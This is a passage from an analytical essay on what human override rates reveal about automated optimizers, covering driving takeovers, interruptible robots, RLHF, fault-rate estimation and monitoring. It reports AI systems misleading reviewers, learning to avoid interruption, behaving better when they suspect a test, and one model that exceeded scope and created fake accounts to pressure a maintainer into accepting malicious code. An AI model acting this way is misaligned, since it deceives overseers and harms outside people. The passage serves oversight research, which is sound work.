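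People are bad at waiting that long because of the complacency and rare faults discussed earlier. Drivers also have limited time to respond. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond when they had to take control. A car at 70 mph covers about 85 metres in that time. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

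That last result suggests real drivers will be slower than the average, because few of them will have practised an hour before. But people react faster when a situation is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only enough time for the average driver would give the slowest drivers far too little.

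Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to take over from an automated car. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Although reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 people crashed while looking at the object. Many seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

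In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the test driver, distracted by a phone, looked back at the road only about one second before. Missed takeovers don't count as disengagements, so a distracted driver makes a car's record look better until it crashes.

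Tesla owners do similar work without being paid or trained for it. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of the system in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system.

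These counts don't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. That would require comparing crash rates per mile for similar drivers on similar roads, and nobody counts the crashes that supervising drivers prevented. The cars in the investigation are also several years old, and Tesla has since strengthened its warnings to inattentive drivers. But five seconds is nearly twice the average response time in the experiments, so slow reactions alone can't explain why so many drivers hit something they could have seen.

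## When the optimizer learns from being overridden

A test driver who takes the wheel can prevent an accident, and adding the takeover to the software's training data may prevent similar accidents later. But software can also learn the wrong lesson from an override, such as avoiding roads where drivers tend to intervene or making its mistakes harder to see.

### Learning from the timing of an intervention

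An optimizer that learns by copying human corrections will also copy any poor ones. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last second instead of learning not to get so close.

RLIF learns from the moment at which a person intervenes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible:

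1. A robot attempts a task while a person watches.
2. If the person intervenes, the robot's last action before the intervention earns a reward of −1. Every other action earns 0.
3. The person can steer for a few steps before handing back control.
4. The algorithm adds every step to its data, retrains the robot to collect as much reward as possible, and starts again.

The optimizer can get more reward only by causing fewer interventions. Reinforcement learning also applies part of each penalty to earlier actions. If the penalty shrinks by a tenth with each step back, an action taken ten steps before the penalised one still receives about 35% of the original penalty.

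Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. The expert usually intervened with about 95% probability when a separate judge rated the expert's action as clearly better than the robot's, and with about 5% probability otherwise. These are, in effect, the catch rate and the false override rate. The table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

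| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |

An expert who can barely do a task can train a robot to do it well, as long as the expert recognises bad actions. Random interventions gave worse results in every comparison, and results worsened as the simulated judge became less accurate. On a real robot arm with a human supervisor, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and then succeeded every time.

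*Q-OIL* (2026) supports the idea that the timing of an override is more reliable than the correction itself. Eight people supervised simulated robots during training. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the robot's behaviour to blame for an intervention. *ReF-HIL* (2026) corrects up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention, while RLIF penalises only one. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out a related problem. When a person rescues a failing attempt and it succeeds, an algorithm that treats every step alike also credits the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

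Humans usually intervene less as these robots learn. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a method that reached 100% success on nearly all its tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours, while the share of time under human control declined. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, and an average success rate 8.6% higher.

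More human help isn't always better. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that people complete the first three to five attempts themselves, then let the robot explore within safety limits and give another full demonstration only after it fails five times in a row.

### Rationing human help

RLIF needs someone to watch the robot constantly. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help, and the human decides in advance how often it may do so. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give it two reasons to ask:

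- **Novelty.** The algorithm trains several versions of the robot's software on different samples of human demonstrations. If they disagree about what to do, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
- **Risk.** The algorithm estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current position. A familiar situation can still be risky, such as lowering a ring onto a peg.

With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help when either score is higher than in 99% of the situations it has encountered before. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below its usual level.

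After training on a simulated peg task, a robot using ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the human chose when to step in. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions per successful training attempt (0.88 instead of 1.49), but they were longer, so the human performed about twice as many actions (44 instead of 20). It therefore saves effort mainly when switching attention is difficult.

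In one study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and people found 33 pairs of cards. With the next best method that let robots ask for help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and people found 21 pairs.

The intervention rate is a poor measure of how good such a robot is, because the thresholds come from the robot's own record, and even a nearly perfect robot has a riskiest 1% of situations. The rate can also exceed the nominal budget because there are two triggers. In the simulated peg task, novelty prompted a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, for a total of almost twice the budget.

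*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticises fixed uncertainty thresholds because they don't adjust as the robot improves. It instead trains the robot to predict when a person would step in. *AutoIntervene* (2026) also automates the return of control, because people often keep steering after the robot has recovered, which fills the training data with situations the robot could already handle. Two rounds of training raised the average success rate across seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points.

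### Overrides that distort the data

Robots in a laboratory usually record who took each action, but business software may not. Without that record, the software can learn the wrong thing even from a good override.

Suppose an algorithm recommends €50 for a shirt every week, and a manager cuts the price to €40 in half of the weeks. The shop sells 10 shirts a week at €50 and 16 at €40, so the lower price brings in €640 instead of €500. If the software records all sales against its own recommendation, the manager's discounts will raise its estimate of sales at €50 to 13 shirts a week, or €650 in revenue, making the worse price look better.

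If the software records the price that customers paid, the same overrides teach it that €40 is better, a price it might never have tried by itself. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consulting firm's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, reports that managers' overrides change the demand data the algorithm learns from, so they affect future recommendations as well as today's price. It also reports that a manager and an algorithm can outperform either alone if the manager's judgment differs enough to teach the algorithm something but isn't too biased. Early overrides are valuable mainly for what the algorithm learns from them, and later ones for correcting its errors.

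This gives a firm a reason to tolerate some overrides that lose money at first. The trials at Zalando and the car-parts chain measured how overrides affected profits during the trial, so they would have missed most of this benefit.

Reviewers' habits can also change while the algorithm is learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* proves that an algorithm can start from past prices without a statistical correction, as long as people's likelihood of approving a given recommendation doesn't change. That likelihood shifted among Zara's franchise managers after the company changed their screens.

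When a human vetoes an action, the data don't include what that action would have done. An algorithm that treats a bail judge's decisions as the right answers will therefore learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

### Learning to avoid interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

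The person who switches the robot off in the rain never meant to discourage it from going out, but the robot can learn to avoid going out anyway. A robot trained with RLIF would too, because RLIF treats every intervention as evidence of a bad action. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch and keep working in the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do. Formally, they compare the agent's learned behaviour with the best possible behaviour, assuming in both cases that no more interruptions occur. The difference in value must shrink to zero over time, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agent has to do during them.

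If a person stopped the robot every time it went outside, it could never learn what carrying boxes was worth. The definition therefore lets the agent ignore some interruptions, as long as the chance of ignoring one falls towards zero. Under one schedule that works in the proofs, this chance is *c* divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps so far. With *c* = 1, the robot ignores 14% of interruptions after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million, which is still too many for an emergency stop. A smaller *c* makes the robot ignore fewer interruptions but gives it less experience of the situations in which people interrupt it.

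Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it values what comes next. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the long-run value of each action. After acting, they update the estimate towards these targets, where γ is a discount on the future:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes

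Once the warehouse robot is outside, its best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. If a person interrupts, it stops instead, which is worth 0. Q-learning updates from the best next action, so without discounting it values going outside at 1 however often a person interrupts, and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa updates from the action the robot actually takes, so it values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by having it update from the action it would have chosen instead of the one forced on it.

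The proofs for these two algorithms assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent damage. The proofs also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can be made safe in this way. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback when an interruption corrects a mistake. Suppose a person stops the robot because it is about to crush a box, and its reward doesn't penalise crushed boxes. A safely interruptible robot will learn nothing from being stopped and will try again. Engineers therefore need to record why someone intervened, so that the robot learns from its mistakes but not from being stopped because of rain. Deleting the interrupted attempts would bias the data, because if people stop the robot whenever a route turns dangerous, only the safe trips along that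 route remain.

### Training for approval

Language models learn from a milder kind of override. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer can get a high rating if it looks right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people's judgment of a model's output. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the output and caught fewer mistakes.

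| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 70% | 52% |

After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

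These numbers are a poor guide to normal RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings never saw the texts, so it could reward arguments only for being plausible. They fixed these problems for the version with general chatbot ratings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting its reward.

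They didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original result is best read as a warning about reviewers who lack the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overseers of capable AI systems may often be in that position.

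Later work supports the general concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop the increase.

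A different training algorithm wouldn't remove the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which studies training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, argues that the root cause is imperfect feedback.

### Two ways to halve the override rate

Suppose a firm trains its optimizer to be overridden less. At first, 10% of proposals are faulty, and the reviewer catches 80% of those and rejects 0.2% of sound proposals. Training could halve the fault rate. It could also make every proposal more persuasive, which would halve both the catch rate and the false override rate. The table shows the results for 10,000 proposals, using the values from the earlier examples (*g* = 10, *L* = 50, *c* = 1 and *k* = 5).

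| | Before training | Half as many faults | More persuasive proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Faults caught | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| Override rate | 8.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Faults that go ahead | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Value per proposal | 6.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

The override rate falls by about half in both cases, but the number of faults that go ahead halves in one and triples in the other. The optimizer that lets through six times as many faults has a slightly lower override rate, so a manager who saw only override rates would slightly prefer it.

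Training will favour whichever way of avoiding overrides is easier to learn, and persuading the reviewer may be easier than being right. An optimizer can also lower its override rate by proposing only what the reviewer would have done anyway, which adds almost no value. Or it can learn exactly how much the reviewer will tolerate, like the budget-maximising official in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

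The firm would do better to reward results it can check independently of the reviewer. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on verified correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

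## What an override rate reveals about misalignment

To judge whether an optimizer is misaligned, overseers first need a rough idea of how often its proposals are faulty. The override rate doesn't give them this directly, because it also depends on the reviewer. But if they know the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate, they can rearrange the earlier formula, *o* = *m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*, to find the fault rate:

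*m* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, because a test misses some people who are ill and flags some who are healthy. An override corresponds to a positive test, and a faulty proposal corresponds to an illness.

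*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study suggested that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected infection rate is (5.3 − 3.1)/(94.1 − 3.1), or 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably wrong.

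### Estimating the fault rate of a coding agent

Claude Code's users reject 3% of its permission requests, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among the requests they saw. Anthropic didn't report how often people reject sound commands, so this table uses several assumed rates.

| False override rate | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
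| 1% | 16% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 3% | 0% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the catch rate comes from planted commands. Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction works only if the error rates carry over to the group under study. Real users may notice more than paid testers did, and an ordinary fault may be easier or harder to spot than a planted one. If real users caught half of all faults and never rejected a sound command, the estimate would fall from 22% to 6%.

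If the reviewer is better than chance at spotting faults, the override rate must lie between the false override rate and the catch rate. An override rate of 3% is therefore enough to show that the reviewer rejects at most 3% of sound proposals and catches at least 3% of faulty ones. If a firm's measured rates break this rule, the formula gives a fault rate below zero or above 100%, which suggests that the firm measured the wrong people or the wrong kind of fault.

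The formula fails for a reviewer who overrides at random, because *d* and *f* are then equal and the calculation divides by zero. This reviewer's override rate would be the same whether every proposal were faulty or none were. If a reviewer is worse than random, the override rate can still be used to calculate the fault rate. For example, if someone catches 10% of faults but rejects 20% of sound proposals, an override rate of 19% implies a fault rate of 10%.

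When most proposals are sound, a small error in *f* causes a large error in the estimated fault rate. Suppose a firm measures a catch rate of 13.6% from 1,053 planted faults and a false override rate of 2% from 1,000 known-sound proposals. If the override rate is 3%, the estimated fault rate is 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from *f*. With 10,000 known-sound proposals, the interval narrows to between 6% and 11%. The HIV survey had the same problem. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the earlier study had included only 32 uninfected people. Firms that test their reviewers should therefore put at least as much effort into testing them on known-sound proposals as on planted faults.

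### A falling override rate

The override rate can change because the reviewer has changed, even if the optimizer hasn't. Managers often watch the trend in overrides instead of the level because they assume the reviewer's bias is steady and will cancel out. Suppose that 5% of proposals are faulty throughout and that the reviewer always rejects 1% of the sound ones. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did over long sessions, the override rate falls from 1.8% to 1.2% even though the optimizer has not improved.

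A manager who still assumed a catch rate of 17% would calculate that the fault rate had dropped from 5% to 1.25%. In fact, the number of faults that go ahead would have risen from 415 to 475 in every 10,000 proposals. To interpret a trend, a firm has to keep measuring the catch rate, preferably at the same points in a working day.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

People can wait to see which approved proposals turn out badly, if their faults eventually come to light. But nobody carries out an overridden proposal, so nobody sees how it would have turned out. When a Zara manager overrides the software's price, for example, the company doesn't learn how much it would have sold at that price.

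The higher the override rate, the less certain the fault rate, because we don't know how many of the rejected commands were faulty. Suppose a programmer rejects 300 of 10,000 commands, and 400 of the approved ones later prove faulty. The fault rate is 4% if all the rejected commands were sound and 7% if all were faulty, which is a narrow enough range to be useful. If the programmer had instead rejected 39% of commands, as Zara's managers did with prices, and the same 400 approved commands had proved faulty, the fault rate could be anywhere from 4% to 43%.

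De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model what a supervisor can learn about a machine that makes a series of high-stakes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor makes each final decision and wants the best choice for the patient in front of her. She revises her opinion of the machine whenever she finds out whether it was right, but she finds out only if she acts, for example by performing the biopsy.

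Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. The doctor agrees in 60 cases that also look suspicious to her, and 40 of those patients have cancer. To her, the machine appears to have been right 67% of the time, though it was right only 50% of the time. She also never learns that 10 of the 40 patients she turned away had cancer, so her own judgment looks better to her than it was.

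De Véricourt and Gurkan find that in some situations the supervisor never makes up her mind about whether the machine is better than she is. She takes its advice into account but keeps overruling it regularly, however many cases she sees. In other situations, she may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from their business school, notes that systematic overriding therefore needn't come from distrust of algorithms.

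A steady override rate need not come from misalignment. Doctors could overrule a machine at the same rate for years simply because they never get the evidence that would show whether it was right. The model probably overstates how hard it is to learn this in medicine, where many missed cancers cause symptoms later. It fits pretrial detention better, because no such evidence emerges about defendants who stay in jail.

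### Filling in the missing cells

Planting faults measures the catch rate directly, but a firm needs quite a few of them. Anthropic's experiment, which used 1,053 planted commands, estimated that testers caught between about 12% and 16% on average. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show which testers were careful. If a firm planted 50 faults for a single reviewer with the same catch rate, the margin of error would be nearly 10 percentage points either way.

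A firm can also ask a second person to review a random sample of proposals without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, because people tend to go along with earlier decisions they have seen. If the firm confirms every fault that either reviewer finds, it can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking how many in the next catch have marks.

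Anthropic's experiment can be used to test this method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The automated check blocked 937 of them, and testers refused 137 of those, or 14.6%. If testers had refused the same share of all dangerous commands, their 143 refusals would imply a total of 978. That is 7% below the real total of 1,053, because people and the automated check tended to overlook the same commands. The error would be much larger for faulty outputs that convince almost every reviewer, and a misaligned optimizer that had learned to please reviewers would produce more of these outputs.

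Carrying out a random share of overridden proposals supplies the outcomes that are otherwise missing. Suppose reviewers override 400 of 10,000 proposals, and the firm carries out 40 of those anyway, chosen at random. If 28 of the 40 turn out to be faulty, about 280 of the 400 overrides were right. Suppose 240 approved proposals also turn out to be faulty. The firm can then fill in the whole table:

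| | Proposal stands | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 9,360 | 120 | 9,480 |
| Faulty proposals | 240 | 280 | 520 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The fault rate is 5.2%, the catch rate is 54% and the false override rate is 1.3%. Forty is a small sample, but the 95% interval for the fault rate is only about 4.6% to 5.8%, because overrides are a small part of the total.

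The retail trials blocked managers' overrides on a large scale, which is reasonable when the decision is the price of a shirt. Nobody should run a command that a programmer has rejected as dangerous, though an engineer could run it on an isolated copy of the system. A firm could also block overrides only where mistakes would be minor, but it might then learn little about serious ones.

When several people review the same kind of proposal, a firm can assign the proposals at random and compare the reviewers, as the bail study did with judges. Each reviewer then faces about the same fault rate, so a large gap between their override rates must come from the reviewers. Suppose Ana and Ben each review 10,000 proposals. Ana overrides 200 and lets 400 faults through, while Ben overrides 600 and lets 300 through. Ben caught 100 more faults than Ana but also rejected 300 more sound proposals. The firm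 can work that out without carrying out any of the overridden proposals, but it still doesn't know how many of Ana's 200 overrides were right.

### Signs of misalignment

Even an exact fault rate doesn't show why proposals are faulty. An optimizer that is wrong 5% of the time may be making ordinary errors, or it may be pursuing the wrong goal competently. Overseers can learn more about the cause from the pattern of overrides than from their rate.

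A chain of shops might use software that raises the price of umbrellas whenever it rains, while managers keep lowering it. If the software were just bad at forecasting demand, its prices would be too low about as often as too high, and managers would correct them in both directions. The probability that at least 70 of 100 corrections would go the same way by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. A strong lean in one direction therefore suggests something other than random error.

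The software could still be missing information. Perhaps some shops are opposite a street stall that sells cheap umbrellas, and the software has no data on the stalls. In that case, the overrides should come mainly from the managers of those shops, and the overrides should stop once the software receives the stalls' prices.

The managers may instead be lowering the price because regular customers resent it and stop coming, while the software's objective counts only today's revenue. Managers in most shops would then override the software, with or without a stall nearby. More sales data wouldn't help and might make things worse, because the software would get better at finding times when customers have no choice but to pay.

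| Cause of the overrides | Mostly in one direction? | Across many reviewers? | Continue when the optimizer gets more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | Yes | Fewer, if the new data improve its forecasts |
| Missing fact | Often | Only those who know the fact | No, once the data include it |
| One reviewer's habit | Often | No | Yes |
| Habit that reviewers share | Often | Yes | Yes |
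| Misalignment | Often | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are identical, which is a serious weakness. Many of Zara's managers cut prices to clear stock, and they kept doing so after the software arrived. These signs made the software look misaligned, but it was maximising revenue, as the company had asked. To separate the two causes, the firm has to decide what it wants and measure it. In the umbrella example, it could leave the software's prices in place in randomly chosen shops and see whether fewer customers come back.

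Signs of misalignment in the overrides also depend on reviewers noticing the problem. An optimizer that pursues the wrong goal but stays within what reviewers will tolerate produces no overrides to analyse.

### Missing information or misalignment in real incidents

Security incidents in 2026 raised this question about Anthropic's Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that relied on what the testers had told it could have mistaken a real company's computer for part of the exercise.

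That explanation works less well for an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to AISI's own investigation (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

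The maintainer was the reviewer deciding whether to accept a proposed change. The fake accounts were therefore an attempt to turn a likely override into an approval. If it had worked, the project's records would have shown one more accepted contribution.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems the company had already reported in earlier models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Nine of 43 runs (21%) are too many for an isolated error, and a tendency that had appeared before is better evidence of misalignment than any single action. But these runs used one model, on a hacking task, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, so 21% isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work.

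### More autonomy and more interruptions

In Anthropic's February 2026 data on Claude Code, as users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they approved everything automatically rose from about 20% to more than 40%, while the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. The same change in behaviour can therefore support opposite conclusions.

On a favourable reading, users found a better way to supervise. Instead of approving each step, they watched the work and stepped in when something went wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic also sees this as a change of strategy. It lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a steadily improving product as other possible reasons for the longer stretches of work.

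On a less favourable reading, users grew tired of the prompts, gave the agent harder jobs and then had to interrupt more often because more was going wrong. The override formula is consistent with both accounts. If 10% of turns contain a fault and users needlessly interrupt 2% of the others, the rise from 5% to 9% would mean that the catch rate rose from 32% to 72%. But if the catch rate stayed at 32%, the same rise would mean that the share of turns with a fault rose from 10% to 23%.

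Interruptions may not have become more frequent relative to the work done, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in one turn. If a turn contained 10 actions for new users and 20 for experienced ones, interruptions would have fallen from one in 200 actions to one in 222.

Anthropic adds that part of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work had probably stopped using it long before then.

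Planting faults in the sessions of both new and experienced users would help settle the matter. If experienced users caught more of them despite approving less, the favourable reading would be right. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers doesn't answer this, because it tracked how many prompts people had seen in a session rather than how many months they had used the product.

### Rare and severe harm

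An override rate is an average, and the faults that matter most may be too rare to affect it noticeably. Suppose a sound proposal adds 10 units of value, but one proposal in 100,000 destroys 1,000,000. The average loss is then 10 units per proposal, which cancels the whole benefit of the sound ones. Yet reviewers who caught every harmful proposal would have an override rate only 0.001 percentage points higher than if they had missed them all.

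Even careful experts would have to check many proposals to show that severe faults are rare. If they examine 1,000 randomly chosen proposals and find no severe fault, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000, they would have to examine about 300,000 proposals without finding a severe fault.

In a search for security incidents, Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. The search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found nothing else as serious, though a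 search by an AI model can also miss incidents.

A clean record is also weak evidence about systems that could do more damage than their predecessors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. If limited abilities are the main reason the risk was low, the record so far gives little assurance about more capable models.

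### When the optimizer recognises a test

All the estimates above assume the optimizer behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A system that can tell when it is being checked could keep its override rate low without being any safer.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and a perfect reviewer sees 1,000 of them. The agent can tell which actions the reviewer will see, and 1% of those are faulty, compared with 10% of the rest. The reviewer overrides 10 actions, for an override rate of 1%, while 900 faulty actions go ahead unseen. Planting faults to test the reviewer wouldn't expose the problem, because the reviewer would catch them all. Checking a random sample of the other 9,000 actions afterwards would expose it, as long as the agent couldn't predict that check as well.

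Current models often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It may have behaved differently in fewer cases than that, since a model can mention the possibility without changing its behavior.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated tests, and a judge then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for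 three earlier models.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test may be on its best behaviour, in which case tests understate its fault rate. But it may also take more risks because it assumes that nothing is real, and tests would then overstate the fault rate. The models that broke into real systems after hearing that they were in a simulation could be examples of this.

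Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring models in real use would be the natural alternative to testing them, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

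Investigators of the Mythos 5 incident ran into the same difficulty. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Researchers can't settle this by repeating the same tests. They would need to vary how realistic a test seems while keeping the task the same, and check whether the model still behaves well when it has no reason to suspect a test.

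## Setting limits on overrides and deciding when to review less

Some institutions set a limit on overrides, even though the override rate alone can't show whether the optimizer or the reviewer is at fault. American bank supervisors began to worry about overrides in the 1990s, when lenders were using credit scores much more. A bank that relies on scores normally lends only to applicants who reach a cut-off, but a loan officer can override the score by lending to someone below the cut-off or refusing someone above it.

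### Bank supervisors and credit scores

In a 1997 bulletin, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of credit scoring that its examiners had found. The OCC didn't define "excessive", but it told banks to track how overrides turned out.

Another supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told examiners of credit card lenders in its 2007 manual *Scoring and Modeling* that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score" and makes it hard to measure whether the scores work. The FDIC accepted that overrides might rise for a while after a bank adopts a new system, until staff trust it.

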